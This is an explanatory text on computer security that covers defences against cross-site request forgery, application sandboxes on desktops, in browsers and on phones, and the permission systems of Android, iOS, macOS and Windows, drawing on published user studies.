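Browsers now indicate more directly how a request started, using the *Fetch Metadata* headers. The most useful one here is `Sec-Fetch-Site`, whose value is `same-origin`, `same-site`, `cross-site` or `none`, where `none` means that the user started the request directly, such as from a bookmark. The forged transfer carries `cross-site`, so the bank can reject it without checking a token. Scripts on web pages can't change the header.

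W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2020) notes that a server in front of the application can make this check, so a site may not have to change its forms. All major browsers have sent the headers since March 2023, but only to https addresses and to a developer's own machine.

Valsorda worked out a procedure that uses `Sec-Fetch-Site` first and falls back on the Origin header:

1. Allow GET and other requests that should only fetch information.
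2. Allow requests from origins that the site has explicitly listed as trusted.
3. If `Sec-Fetch-Site` is present, allow `same-origin` and `none`, and reject everything else.
4. If both `Sec-Fetch-Site` and Origin are missing, allow the request.
5. Otherwise, allow the request only if the host in the Origin header matches the host that the request was sent to.

Valsorda justifies the fourth step by arguing that any browser released since 2020 would have sent at least one of the headers, so the request probably came from another kind of program, which doesn't hold the customer's cookies. But some privacy extensions remove the Origin header, and some network equipment removes both headers. OWASP's *Cross-Site Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends blocking requests without the headers when they affect something sensitive. Blocking is the better choice for a bank transfer, even if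 it inconveniences a few customers.

Version 1.25 of the programming language Go includes Valsorda's procedure in its standard library. Microsoft planned to use the headers in .NET 11, according to Lock, in *Understanding the Fetch Metadata HTTP headers*, and the makers of the PHP framework Nette call them a "systemic solution" in *A Quarter Century of CSRF. Now the Browser Finally Handles It*. OWASP advises developers to use their framework's built-in protection where it exists, whether it relies on tokens or Fetch Metadata. It recommends `SameSite` mainly as an additional layer. (The cheat sheet also lists Firefox among the browsers that made `Lax` the default, which Mozilla's bug tracker contradicts.)

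### Attacks that get past the defences

The following table shows which attacks succeed if the bank has only one of these defences. It assumes that the bank ties each token to a session, requires an exact match for the Origin header, and follows Valsorda's procedure for Fetch Metadata.

| Attack | Token | Origin check | `SameSite=Lax` | Fetch Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form on `attacker.example` | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
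| Form on `blog.bank.example` | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Link that moves money by GET | Succeeds unless the bank checks tokens on GET | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Forged login | Fails only if the login form has a token | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Script injected into the bank's page | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

`SameSite` doesn't protect the bank from its own subdomains because a *site* is larger than an origin. A site normally includes a registered domain, such as `bank.example`, and everything under it. An old marketing blog on a subdomain is often easier to break into than the bank's main application, and an attacker who controls the blog can submit the transfer form with the customer's cookie attached. According to Valsorda, Firefox and Safari also count `http://bank.example` as the same site for these cookies, so an attacker on the network could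 send the form from a fake unencrypted page. The bank can reduce this risk with *HSTS*, a setting that makes browsers use only https for its pages.

GET causes trouble when a site uses it to change something. The web's rules say that GET requests should have no side effects, but some developers ignore them. If the bank accepts transfers this way, an attacker doesn't need a form:

```
https://bank.example/transfer?to=mallory&amount=1000
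```

With `Lax`, the browser attaches the cookie if the customer clicks this link. With `None`, the attacker can use the address as the source of an image, and the browser sends the request as soon as the page loads. An attacker could also post such an image on a forum within the bank's own site, so that the request comes from the right origin. Most defences let GET requests through so that links between sites keep working. The bank can prevent these attacks by accepting transfers only by POST.

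In a forged login, the attacker's page logs the victim's browser in to a site with the attacker's own name and password. Barth and colleagues described how a dishonest shop could do this to a customer who pays with PayPal. After the customer logs in to PayPal, the shop's page silently logs the browser in to the shop owner's account. If the customer then adds a credit card, PayPal stores it in that account. An attacker can also log a victim in to a search engine and later read the victim's searches in the account's history.

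`SameSite` doesn't stop forged logins because they need no existing cookie. Developers also tend to forget tokens on login forms, since the visitor has no session yet to tie a token to. The site can create a temporary session for the visitor before login and replace it afterwards.

An attacker can also misuse the site's own JavaScript. Suppose a script on the bank's page reads an address from the part of the link after the # sign, then sends a POST request to that address with the customer's token. An attacker can send the customer a link that contains the address of a harmful action. OWASP calls this *client-side CSRF*. The request comes from the bank's origin and includes a valid token, so the defences don't detect it. The script needs to choose from a fixed list of harmless addresses instead.

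### Why cross-site scripting defeats them all

The defences work only if the attacker's code runs outside the bank's origin. If the attacker can inject a script into a page on `bank.example`, the script can request the transfer form, read the token from it and submit a transfer with that token. The browser attaches the cookie and puts the bank's address in the Origin header. It also sends `Sec-Fetch-Site: same-origin`, which is accurate because the request started in the bank's origin.

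The browser can't distinguish the injected script from the bank's own scripts because both belong to the same principal. Barth warns that withholding a right from one part of an origin is ineffective, because that part can usually get the right from another part. A site therefore needs defenses against cross-site scripting beyond the same-origin policy.

For important actions such as transfers, OWASP also suggests asking for the password again or for a one-time code. An injected script doesn't have either, but it could show the customer a convincing form to collect them.

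## Sandboxes on desktops, in browsers and on phones

The same-origin policy protects the data of other websites. To protect a visitor's files, camera and other programs, browsers use a *sandbox*, an enforced limit on what a running program can reach. Phones run every third-party app in a sandbox, while desktops use one for only some programs.

Suppose Ana installs a torch program that turns her screen white. Hidden code in it looks for her SSH keys (files that let her log in to remote servers), the cookies that keep her logged in to websites, and her contacts. The program has a valid signature, and its author wrote the hidden code on purpose, so neither code signing nor memory protection stops it.

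### How a sandbox works

An operating system runs each program as one or more *processes*. A process has its own memory, and the processor keeps it out of other processes' memory unless the kernel grants access. To open a file, use the network or turn on the camera, the process has to make a *system call*, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel can therefore check each of these requests.

If the torch program runs in a sandbox, its search for SSH keys goes like this:

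1. The hidden code makes a system call to open `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`.
2. The kernel looks up the policy for this process, which allows access only to the program's own folder.
3. The kernel returns an error instead of the file.

The kernel keeps the sandbox policy where the process can't change it. If a library inside the program checked file access instead, malicious code could skip the library and make the system call directly. MalwareTech's *Advanced Desktop Application Sandboxing via AppContainer* (2015) explains that this fails against the Windows sandbox because Windows checks access in the kernel.

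Most programs need some exceptions to their sandbox's limits. A photo editor, for example, has to open the user's photos. A *broker*, a separate process with more rights, can handle such requests. The editor asks the broker to show an "Open" dialog, Ana chooses a picture, and the broker gives the editor access to that picture only. Her choice also grants the permission, much like the capabilities that Hardy preferred for Tymshare's compiler. This only works if a person made the choice, so Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* lists simulating the user's input in Open and Save dialogs among the things a sandboxed Mac app can't do.

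### Desktop programs without a sandbox

On a classic desktop, the torch program runs with all of Ana's rights, so the kernel lets it open the key and it doesn't need to exploit a flaw. Mayrhofer and colleagues give browser login tokens and cryptocurrency wallet keys as examples of what malicious code can steal this way.

Desktops have added protection for some kinds of data. macOS asks the user before a program reads the contacts database, and Chrome on Windows encrypts its cookies so that other programs can't easily use them. Ana can also put a passphrase on her SSH key. But a program she runs can still read many of her other files.

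### Windows

Windows 8 introduced a sandbox called *AppContainer*. Microsoft's */APPCONTAINER* says developers must use it for Universal Windows apps, a type of app Microsoft designed for its store. Microsoft's *AppContainer isolation* explains that Windows identifies each sandboxed process by both its user and its app. The principal is therefore Ana's use of a particular app, instead of Ana herself. By default, the app can't use the camera, microphone or location, and it can't interfere with other programs' processes or windows.

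Most traditional Windows programs run outside AppContainer. Microsoft's *Win32 app isolation* describes a way to run them inside it. The developer must package the program and declare the resources it needs. A tool helps identify these by running the program in a learning mode that allows every access and records the ones a sandbox would have blocked. When the user selects a file, a broker opens that one file for the program, according to Microsoft's explanation in gHacks' *Improved Windows Security?*.

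Developers don't have to use this feature. Sanfilippo (2023) concludes in *Win32 App Isolation* that it protects against unintended breaches rather than rogue apps. An honest developer can use it to limit the damage if an attacker takes over the program, but the torch program's developer would leave it out. If Ana is suspicious, she can try the program in Windows Sandbox, a temporary virtual machine whose contents are deleted when she closes it.

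### macOS

Apple has required *App Sandbox* for apps in the Mac App Store since 2012, but it is optional for apps from elsewhere. Each sandboxed app gets a *container*, a folder it uses as its home directory. To access anything else, the app needs *entitlements*, named rights that the developer lists in the app and that the app's signature protects from alteration. *State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, 2019) counted roughly 50 documented entitlements related to the sandbox, including ones for the microphone and for network connections.

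A Mac app starts without a sandbox. The *dynamic linker*, which loads a program's libraries, looks for the sandbox entitlement, prepares the policy and makes a system call to turn the sandbox on. Only then should the app's own code run. But the linker runs inside the app's process, so the app escapes the sandbox if it can run its own code before that call. Blochberger and colleagues found 17 apps that had the sandbox entitlement but ran without a sandbox. Apple has since fixed the flaw that made this possible.

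Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova, in *R+R*, repeated the study five years later and added open-source apps. Both teams launched each app and asked the operating system whether it was in a sandbox:

| Where the apps came from | Sandboxed in the 2019 study | Sandboxed in the 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 94% | 99% |
| MacUpdate, an independent download site | 11% | 26% |
| GitHub and Homebrew (open-source apps) | Not studied | 18% |

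The rise on MacUpdate is uncertain because the later figure comes from only 564 apps, and the researchers didn't check how many of them were also in the earlier study. They also compared 50 apps available both in the App Store and as open-source downloads, and found that 23 had a sandbox only in the App Store version. Many developers therefore seem to use the sandbox because Apple requires it.

A malicious app can also misuse the access it has. Blochberger and colleagues describe a messaging app that silently uploads the contacts it is allowed to read. About two thirds of the sandboxed App Store apps in the 2024 study could make network connections. Apple's reviewers look at an app's entitlements and may ask the developer to justify them. When Apple introduced App Sandbox in 2011, it told developers that the sandbox was a "last line of defense, not antivirus".

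### Linux

Programs from a Linux distribution's own repository usually run without a sandbox, according to Hack Liberty's *Sandboxing Applications on Desktop Linux*. Linux does offer several tools for building one.

*seccomp* filters system calls. A process gives the kernel a set of rules, and the kernel checks every later call against them. A video decoder might need only a few of the several hundred calls that Linux offers, so it can give up the rest. But seccomp can't allow one file and forbid another, because it checks only the numbers passed with a call, and a file name is text stored elsewhere in the process's memory.

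Landlock can make that distinction. Its purpose is to restrict ambient rights, such as access to the whole file system (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). A policy attaches rights, such as reading files or creating folders, to part of the file system (CS50, *Landlock*). Any process can restrict itself this way, even without administrator rights, and the policy also applies to programs that it starts later. The torch program's developer wouldn't do this, but Ana could start the program from a launcher that has already restricted itself.

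*Flatpak*, a package format for desktop apps, includes a sandbox whose brokers are called *portals*. Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions* advises developers to use portals instead of asking for access to all of the user's files, but many don't follow this advice. *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux*, by Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, examined 283 apps available both as Flatpaks and as Snaps, a similar format. It found that 90.1% of the Snaps had a sandbox that the app couldn't tamper with, but only 58.3% of the Flatpaks did.

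An app that can write anywhere in Ana's home folder can escape its sandbox by adding a command to a file that her command interpreter runs when it starts. The command then runs outside the sandbox. Dunlap and colleagues also found that the policies for the Flatpak and Snap versions of the same app often differed. One version might have broad file access that the other lacked, which suggests packagers struggle to work out what access an app needs.

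### Browsers and Site Isolation

Modern browsers split their work between processes. A *renderer process* interprets the page and runs its scripts, but has very few rights. The main *browser process* has more rights and acts as the renderer's broker, for example when the visitor chooses a file to upload. A malicious page that takes over the renderer still can't open Ana's SSH keys.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains that browsers adopted this design to stop web pages from installing malware. But one renderer process could still hold pages from several sites. If an attacker's page displayed Ana's bank in a frame, both pages could be in the same process, where only the renderer's own checks kept them apart.

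In 2018 researchers published *Spectre*, an attack that could get around those checks even if the browser had no bugs. Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded may remain in its *cache*, a small, fast memory. An attacker's script can cause a wrong prediction that makes the processor read a secret byte and then load data from a memory location that depends on the byte's value. The script then times its own reads of the possible locations. The fastest read is from the location in the cache, which reveals the secret byte.

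Browser makers first made their browsers' clocks less precise so that scripts would have a harder time measuring timing differences. Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze, quoted by The Hacker News (2021), argued that the only way to get the necessary protection was to put different sites in separate processes.

*Site Isolation*, which Google built for Chrome, limits each renderer process to pages from one site. If an attacker's page embeds a frame from a bank, the frame runs in a separate process, which keeps the bank's data out of the memory that the attacker's script can read with Spectre. The browser process also keeps track of which site each renderer belongs to instead of relying on what the renderer reports, so it refuses if the attacker's renderer requests the bank's cookies.

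The browser process also withholds other sites' HTML, XML and JSON files if their contents match their labels. It can't withhold images or scripts, because pages may embed those from any site. Pages on `bank.example` and `blog.bank.example` can share a process because they belong to the same site. Google chose to separate sites rather than origins partly because up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that lets a running page change its origin.

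Reis and colleagues report that Site Isolation increased Chrome's memory use by 9–13% and page loading times by less than 2.25%. It needed almost 450,000 lines of code, largely because browsers had been designed to keep all of a page's frames in one process. Wu and colleagues cite Site Isolation as a precedent for isolating chatbots' add-on apps.

Chrome has used Site Isolation for all sites on desktops since 2018. On Android, it covers sites that users log in to, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. Firefox began introducing its own version in 2021. Safari probably didn't have Site Isolation on by default in May 2026, when Liu (2026) proposed a test setting in WebKit's bug tracker that would imitate this.

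### Android

Android gives each app its own user ID and a private folder. If Ana installs the torch program as an Android app, it runs under a different ID from her browser, so the kernel stops it from opening the browser's cookies.

User IDs alone weren't enough. An app could accidentally make its private files readable by other apps, and system processes that ran as root, the administrator account, were hardly restricted. Since Android 5, *SELinux* has applied a central policy to apps and system processes. The kernel permits only what this policy lists, and an app can't loosen the policy by changing the permissions on its files.

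Apps could also attack the kernel through the system calls and special files they had access to. Mayrhofer and colleagues give the share of app-reachable kernel vulnerabilities that involved three of these interfaces:

| Kernel interface | Purpose | Share of vulnerabilities that apps could reach | Android's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ioctl` | Sends commands to device drivers | 59% | Restricted its use in Android 6 |
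| `perf_event_open` | Measures performance | 11% | Restricted its use in Android 7 |
| debugfs | Helps developers debug the kernel | 9% | Removed apps' access in Android 6 |

Android could therefore block apps from reaching many kernel flaws without finding or fixing them. Apps still need some `ioctl` commands, so the restriction couldn't block access to all the flaws in the first row. Android 8 went further and applied a seccomp filter to every app.

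Android protects files outside apps' private folders with a separate rule, *scoped storage*, introduced in Android 10. It limits an app to its own folder in the shared storage area and to media files it created. Apps that still relied on the old, broader access were exempt until Android 11.

Android also isolates parts of the system that handle untrusted files. About 80% of the serious vulnerabilities in its media components were in software *codecs*, which decode audio and video. Android 10 moved these codecs into a tightly restricted sandbox, so an attacker who takes one over with a malicious video gains few rights.

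### iPhones

iOS also gives each third-party app a folder of its own, at a random location. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* explains that an app can get other information only through services that the system provides. The operating system's files are on a read-only partition.

Unlike Android, iOS runs all third-party apps under the same user ID, called "mobile", so it relies on the sandbox policy to keep them apart. According to 8kSec's *Reading iOS Sandbox Profiles*, App Store apps all have the same basic policy, and their signed entitlements account for the differences in what they can do. Developers can leave the sandbox out of a Mac app but not an iOS app. Blochberger and colleagues note that the iOS kernel stops any app that has no container.

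### What the torch program gets

The following table assumes that each sandbox works correctly and that the torch program has no unusually broad access:

| What it looks for | Ordinary desktop program | Sandboxed Mac app | Web page | Phone app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH keys | Can read the files | Can read them only if Ana selects them | Can read them only if she uploads them | Can't read keys that another app keeps in its private folder |
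| Browser cookies | Can read the cookie file, though some browsers encrypt it | Can't read them | Can read only some of its own site's cookies | Can't read them |
| Contacts | Can read any that are in her files, but macOS protects its contacts database | Needs an entitlement and her consent | Gets none, except those she picks in a browser with a contact picker | Needs her permission |

On a phone, the hidden code can still request access to Ana's contacts. If she grants it, the app can upload them without breaking the sandbox's rules.

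### How sandboxes fail

A process can escape its sandbox by exploiting a flaw in the kernel. Mayrhofer and colleagues report that hardware drivers from chip makers account for the vast majority of Android's kernel vulnerabilities. These drivers run inside the Linux kernel, where Android can't sandbox them.

Android therefore keeps some cryptographic keys in a separate protected environment, so even an attacker who controls the kernel can't copy them. The attacker may still be able to use them unless the app requires Ana to unlock each key with a PIN or fingerprint.

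Brokers are another target because they have more rights than the programs they serve. Microsoft's *Analyzing CVE-2025-31191* (2025) describes a flaw in how macOS remembers the files a user has chosen. The system gives the app a signed token, called a security-scoped bookmark, that lets it reopen the file later. Microsoft found that a sandboxed app could replace the secret used to sign these tokens and then escape the sandbox without any action by the user.

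Flatpak's broker had an injection flaw. An app could supply `--bind` where a portal expected a command name, and the program that sets up the sandbox interpreted it as an option. The app could then run commands outside the sandbox. Linux Journal's *When Flatpak’s Sandbox Cracks* also describes how a malicious app could replace its data folder with a link to another folder, such as the one with Ana's SSH keys. Flatpak followed the link and gave the app access, which made Flatpak a confused deputy. Flatpak's developers have fixed both flaws.

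An attacker who wants to take over a phone through a web page usually needs a *chain* of flaws: one to control the renderer, another to leave its sandbox and often a third to control the kernel. All of them have to work on the same version of the system, and the phone's maker can break the chain by fixing any one of them. In October 2025 Apple raised its top reward to $2 million for reports of chains comparable to those used by commercial spyware companies. The reward shows how much such a chain is worth to Apple, which isn't the same as the cost of developing one. By contrast, the torch program can steal files from an ordinary desktop without exploiting any flaw.

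### Web pages inside apps

Many phone apps show web pages in a *web view*, a browser component built into the app. Since Android 8, web views have interpreted pages in an isolated process, according to Mayrhofer and colleagues. This limits the damage if a malicious page takes over the process. However, the app may still deliberately let pages use some of its functions through a *bridge*.

Suppose a shopping app has Ana's permission to read her contacts. It gives its own web pages a function called `getContacts()` so that she can invite friends. If she follows a link to an attacker's page and the app opens it in the same web view, that page can call the function too. The app then reads the contacts and returns them to the page. The kernel doesn't block this because the app is using a permission that Ana granted, and the same-origin policy doesn't apply because the data comes from the app instead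 of another website.

If a shopping app opens an outside link in its web view, the page may be able to call the app's functions through a JavaScript bridge and so use the app's permissions. This makes the app a confused deputy. On Android, the older type of bridge makes its functions available to every frame in the web view, so even an advert on the shop's own page could call them. The developer can open outside links in the phone's normal browser, or use a newer type of bridge that accepts calls only from origins the developer has listed.

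Web views can also put the visitor at risk from the app, which can run its own scripts in any page it displays and so read a password Ana types there. The torch app can't read her browser's cookies, but it could show her bank's real login page in a web view and collect what she enters.

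## Permissions: who grants access, and how well it works

A phone's sandbox keeps apps away from Ana's location, contacts and camera, but a weather app needs her location. A *permission* is a named right to use such a resource, which the system grants or refuses to each app. For the most personal data, the decision is mainly the user's, and researchers have repeatedly tested how well users make it.

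### One request for location

Suppose Ana installs a weather app on an Android phone and taps "Forecast for my area":

1. Before publishing the app, its developer listed the location permission in the *manifest*, a file that comes with the app. The app can't ask for a permission that is missing from this list.
2. When Ana taps the button, the app asks Android to show the location prompt. Android draws the prompt itself, so the app can't change the standard wording.
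3. Ana chooses "While using the app". Android records her answer in a central list that apps can't edit.
4. The app asks the *location service*, a separate system process, for her position.
5. The location service looks up whether the app's user ID has the location permission.
6. The service returns the position if it does, and refuses if it doesn't.

The app can't impersonate another app, because the kernel supplies the user ID that the service looks up. The service checks the list at every request, so Ana can withdraw the permission later.

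For most Android permissions, the service that holds the data checks whether an app has permission. Mayrhofer and colleagues name internet access as an exception. Apps open network connections through the kernel, so the kernel has to check that permission.

### Android's five classes of permission

Android never asks Ana about many of its permissions. It has five classes, which run from the least to the most serious:

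| Class | Examples | How an app gets the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-only | Internet access | Android grants it at installation without asking |
| Runtime | Location, contacts, camera | The user agrees to a prompt |
| Special access | Reading notifications, installing other apps | The user turns it on in the settings, because the app can't show a prompt for it |
| Privileged | Billing through the mobile operator | The phone's maker grants it to particular pre-installed apps |
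| Signature | Configuring the network interface | Android grants it to software signed with the same key as the component that defined the permission |

Android groups related runtime permissions to reduce the number of prompts. If an app requests permission to both read and change Ana's contacts, she sees one prompt.

Android puts internet access in its lowest permission class because almost every app needs it. As a result, an app with access to a user's contacts can usually also upload them without a separate prompt.

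### Consent from three parties

Under Android's rule of *multi-party consent*, an action can go ahead only if the user, the developer and the platform all agree. For the forecast, the developer agreed by listing the permission, Ana by accepting the prompt, and the platform by letting the location service reply.

When Ana sends a picture from a photo app to a chat app, the photo app's developer consents by offering the picture, and the chat app's developer consents by writing code that accepts it. Android gives the chat app only temporary access to that one picture, so the app doesn't need permission to read her other pictures.

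The platform can also refuse something everyone else wants. For example, when a mobile operator's app changes the phone's network settings, Android checks the change against the country's regulations. The developer's veto can also inconvenience Ana, because she can't give another app permission to read her messages from the chat app's private folder, even if the chat app offers no way to export them.

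### From a list at installation to a prompt at first use

In early versions of Android, users saw a list of an app's permissions before installing it and could either accept them all or cancel.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people used Android's list of app permissions. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 in a lab choose and install apps on their own phones. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions, and 42% of the lab group had never noticed that the list existed.

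The survey also showed people three permissions and asked what each one let an app do. Only 8 of 302 people (3%) answered all three questions correctly. One permission allowed an app to make phone calls, but Android listed it under the heading "Services that cost you money". About 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card, while 35% knew it could make calls.

The marking was strict, since many questions had several right choices and people had to pick all of them. About half of all answers included at least one right choice. A fifth of the people in the lab could describe a time when an app's permissions had made them cancel an installation, so the list helped a minority.

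iPhones already asked about location and contacts when an app first tried to use them. Android adopted this approach with version 6 in 2015. A prompt at first use gives people more context, because they can see what they were doing when the app asked.

But apps also use permissions while running unseen. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones recorded 27 million requests for resources that needed a permission. In 75% of cases, the user had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off.

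The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app made a sensitive request. In one case, a person was playing Solitaire when Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location. The researchers later showed participants 423 of these screenshots, and the participants said they would have blocked 35% of the requests. Their most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data. One said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." These answers were hypothetical, though, and actually refusing a request might have stopped an app from working.

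These results suggest a weakness in asking only once. Ana may let an app use her location while she looks at a map, but not expect it to keep doing so when the phone is in her pocket. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), a later field study, found that a user's first answer was wrong for about one in seven of the requests that followed.

Android later added narrower choices. Version 10 let users allow location "only while using the app", and version 11 extended this to the camera and microphone. An app also counts as in use while it shows a permanent notification, so a navigation app can keep giving directions when the screen is off. Android 11 also introduced one-time grants and began removing permissions from apps that had not been opened for several months.

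### iPhones, browsers and Macs

iPhone users can similarly allow access to their location once, while using the app, or not at all, and can choose to share only an approximate position, as on newer Android phones. Unlike Android's prompt, the iPhone's must include the developer's reason for the request. In *Intent-Aware Permission Architecture*, Rahman, Miller and colleagues (2022) criticise Android's prompt for identifying the data but not what the app will do with it.

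Repeated requests could wear users down, so iOS and Android limit them. After one refusal, an iPhone app normally can't show the same prompt again, and the user has to allow access in the settings. Android stops showing the prompt after a second refusal.

In a browser, each permission applies to a website instead of an app. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) lists three possible states, "granted", "denied" and "prompt", where "prompt" means the user hasn't decided yet. An employer can set Chrome to refuse camera access to every site, so employees are never asked.

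Websites need permission at two levels. For a site to use the camera on Ana's phone, the phone must first allow the browser to use it, and the browser must then allow the site.

Browsers have for years differed in how long they remember a user's answer to a permission request. The rules for sharing location with websites required the user's express permission in most cases, but *Privacy Issues of the W3C Geolocation API* (2010) pointed out that they didn't say whether that permission should expire. *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions* (2020) compared 14 browser versions and listed nine that never asked again and five that did. Granting permanent permission to a website is riskier than granting it to an app, because the site can send different code at the next visit.

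macOS also asks before a program uses the camera, microphone, location or contacts, and since 2019 it has asked about the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. Users have to grant the broadest rights, such as reading the whole disk, in the system settings. But the prompts protect only the resources on Apple's list, which doesn't include the folder with Ana's SSH keys.

macOS also has trouble deciding which program is asking. When Ana runs a command in Terminal, the system usually treats the command's requests as Terminal's own. If she has given Terminal access to the whole disk, every command she runs there gets it too.

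### Windows

For years, Windows had individual permissions for some types of app but not for traditional desktop programs. Microsoft's *App permissions* warns that the privacy settings can't control what those programs use. Desktop programs shared one camera switch, so anyone who wanted to use a webcam in Chrome also had to allow other desktop programs to use it, according to Windows Central's *Windows 11 will soon let you block camera and mic access*.

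In February 2026, Microsoft announced phone-style permission prompts as part of a plan called *User Transparency and Consent*. The prompts would cover access to files, the camera and the microphone, as well as attempts to install other unwanted software. Users would be able to see which programs had access and withdraw it. Microsoft promised to introduce the changes in phases and said that "well-behaved" existing apps would continue to work.

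The first controls appeared in an experimental version of Windows in August. Huculak (2026) reports in *Build 26220.9836 for Windows 11 25H2 finally gives you more control* that they reached the more stable Beta channel on 30 October. The controls let users allow or refuse each desktop program access to the camera, microphone and location, and a program had to ask before using any of these for the first time. At that point the controls were still only in test versions.

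Programs that already had access keep it. This avoids breaking video calls, but it also lets a program that has been spying on someone continue until that person finds it in the list. Finding it may be difficult, because some programs appear under unexpected names and others are marked "Unsigned" when Windows can't verify their publisher. Android has less of this problem because every app has a signature and its own user ID.

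The test controls also don't cover files, although Microsoft's plan does. Files will probably be harder to control, because a backup program or a code editor may open thousands of them in a few minutes.

### How people answer

To find out what people do when they see a real prompt, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recruited Android users in ten countries and regions through online adverts. Participants installed an app that recorded their decisions for 30 days and sometimes asked about their reasons. The 1,719 people who finished made 36,152 decisions:

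| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 16.7% |
| Microphone | 30% |
| Calendar | 25% |
| Contacts | 19% |
| Location | 15% |
| Storage | 12% |
| Any request the user expected at that moment | 12.2% |
| Any request the user did not expect | 26.9% |

People refused far fewer requests in the larger study than they wanted to block in the 2015 study. The results are compatible because the 2015 study also included requests that apps made in the background, while a prompt often appears just after someone has tried to use a feature. People in the larger study most often agreed because they wanted to use such a feature. When they refused, they often said that they didn't use the feature or that the app shouldn't need the permission.

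The sample probably wasn't typical. Everyone in it had agreed to let researchers monitor their phone for $10, and another 2,207 people joined but left early. More cautious people may refuse permissions more often.

The study also found that people refused only 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation from the app, compared with 15.4% of the others. But these rates leave out many refusals. Some apps show their own message first, with a "Not now" button, and don't trigger Android's prompt if the user taps it. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals in English alone. By a rough estimate, adding them to the roughly 1,800 explained requests would raise the refusal rate for explained requests to about 28%, so the study can't show that explanations make people more willing to agree.

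Explanations can also be wrong. The same paper cites an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps that found a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect.

Users also have trouble remembering what they allowed. Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, followed 132 people for two weeks, most of them young Europeans. They had about 280 granted permissions each. The researchers regularly asked whether a particular app currently had a particular permission:

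| | App had the permission | App did not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 49% | 34% |
| Wrong answer | 21% | 31% |
| "I don't know" | 30% | 36% |

The 21% matters most for privacy, because these people thought an app had no access when it did. They are unlikely to look for a permission they don't know about. Android 12 added a "Privacy Dashboard" that shows which apps have recently used which permissions, but 11 of the 20 participants who had it didn't know it existed.

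The participants' phones still recorded 1,802 withdrawn permissions in two weeks. Android may have withdrawn some of them automatically, but people often changed several settings in one session. People's most common reason for withdrawing a permission was that they didn't need the feature.

### Prompt fatigue

People who see too many prompts start approving them without reading, which researchers call *prompt fatigue*. Felt and colleagues saw signs of it in their lab study. Ten participants knew about the permission list but didn't look at it, and three of them said they used to. Another participant had once worried about apps that requested her location, but stopped because so many did. At the time, about 90% of apps showed at least one permission warning.

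A system that asked about every use of a permission would interrupt people too often to be usable. Wijesekera and colleagues found that apps read a person's location, text messages or browsing history, or sent a text, about 5,100 times a day per person, or once every 17 seconds.

Asking the user only once is bearable, but the answer is often wrong for later requests. Researchers have suggested that software could learn which requests a user would find surprising and ask only about those. This would reduce prompts, but the user wouldn't notice when the software wrongly allowed a request.

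### Choosing as a way of granting

A picker lets users grant access without a separate permission prompt. When Ana adds a picture to a message, Android's *Photo Picker* shows her whole library in a window that the app can't read, and the app receives only the picture she taps. She has to choose a picture anyway, so granting access takes no extra effort. Contact pickers work the same way for a single phone number, and so does the "Open" dialog of a sandboxed desktop program for a file.

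Felt and colleagues mention *user-driven access control*, a proposal from other researchers to build permissions into actions like these. It can also work for sensors. For example, Apple gives developers a location button that iOS draws inside their apps. Tapping it shares the user's position for that session, and iOS asks for confirmation the first time.

Mayrhofer and colleagues say that where possible, Android prefers pickers, which let the user select specific items to share, to broad permissions. With a photo picker, the user understands the choice, and a mistake exposes one picture instead of thousands. A picker also follows the principle of least privilege more closely than any prompt for access to all photos.

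Pickers don't suit every task. An app that backs up all of Ana's pictures needs the whole library, and an app that tracks her runs needs her location for an hour. An app that can draw over other apps might cover a button with something that looks harmless and trick her into tapping the button. Android 6 moved this permission into the special access class, so an app can no longer get it through a simple prompt.

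### How access spreads beyond the grant

When a user grants a permission, the prompt names only the app, but the app usually contains code from several companies. An advertising library, for example, runs under the app's user ID and can use the same permissions. Prange and colleagues cite research showing that apps often request permissions for such libraries rather than for their own main functions.

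An app can also use its permission on behalf of another app. Suppose the weather app lets other apps request the local forecast. The torch app has no location permission, but it can request the forecast and learn which town Ana is in. The location service provides her position because the request comes from the weather app, which has permission. The weather app is then a confused deputy, like a shopping app that gives her contacts to a web page.

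Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues named this problem *permission re-delegation* in 2011 and demonstrated it using Android's built-in apps. They proposed that the system temporarily reduce an app's permissions when the app receives a message from one with fewer permissions. In the example, the weather app would lose access to her location while it handled the torch app's request.

This can break useful cooperation, because some apps deliberately use their permissions on behalf of other apps. Android instead leaves the decision to developers, who can require callers to have a certain permission. Under multi-party consent, the weather app's developer agreed to share the forecast by offering it to other apps, but Ana never agreed to share her location with the torch app.

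Some apps bypass the permission check through a *side channel*, a source that reveals protected information indirectly. In the 2015 field study, apps mostly worked out the phone's location from mobile phone masts and Wi-Fi networks, and Android showed its GPS icon for only 0.04% of location requests.

In a 2019 study, Joel Reardon and colleagues tested more than 88,000 Android apps for such leaks. Some apps read the hardware address of the Wi-Fi router, which databases can match to a place, and others read the coordinates stored in photos. Some advertising libraries left the phone's identification number in shared storage, where apps without permission to access the number could read it. Google closed several of these routes in Android 10, for example by requiring a separate permission to read the location stored in a photo.

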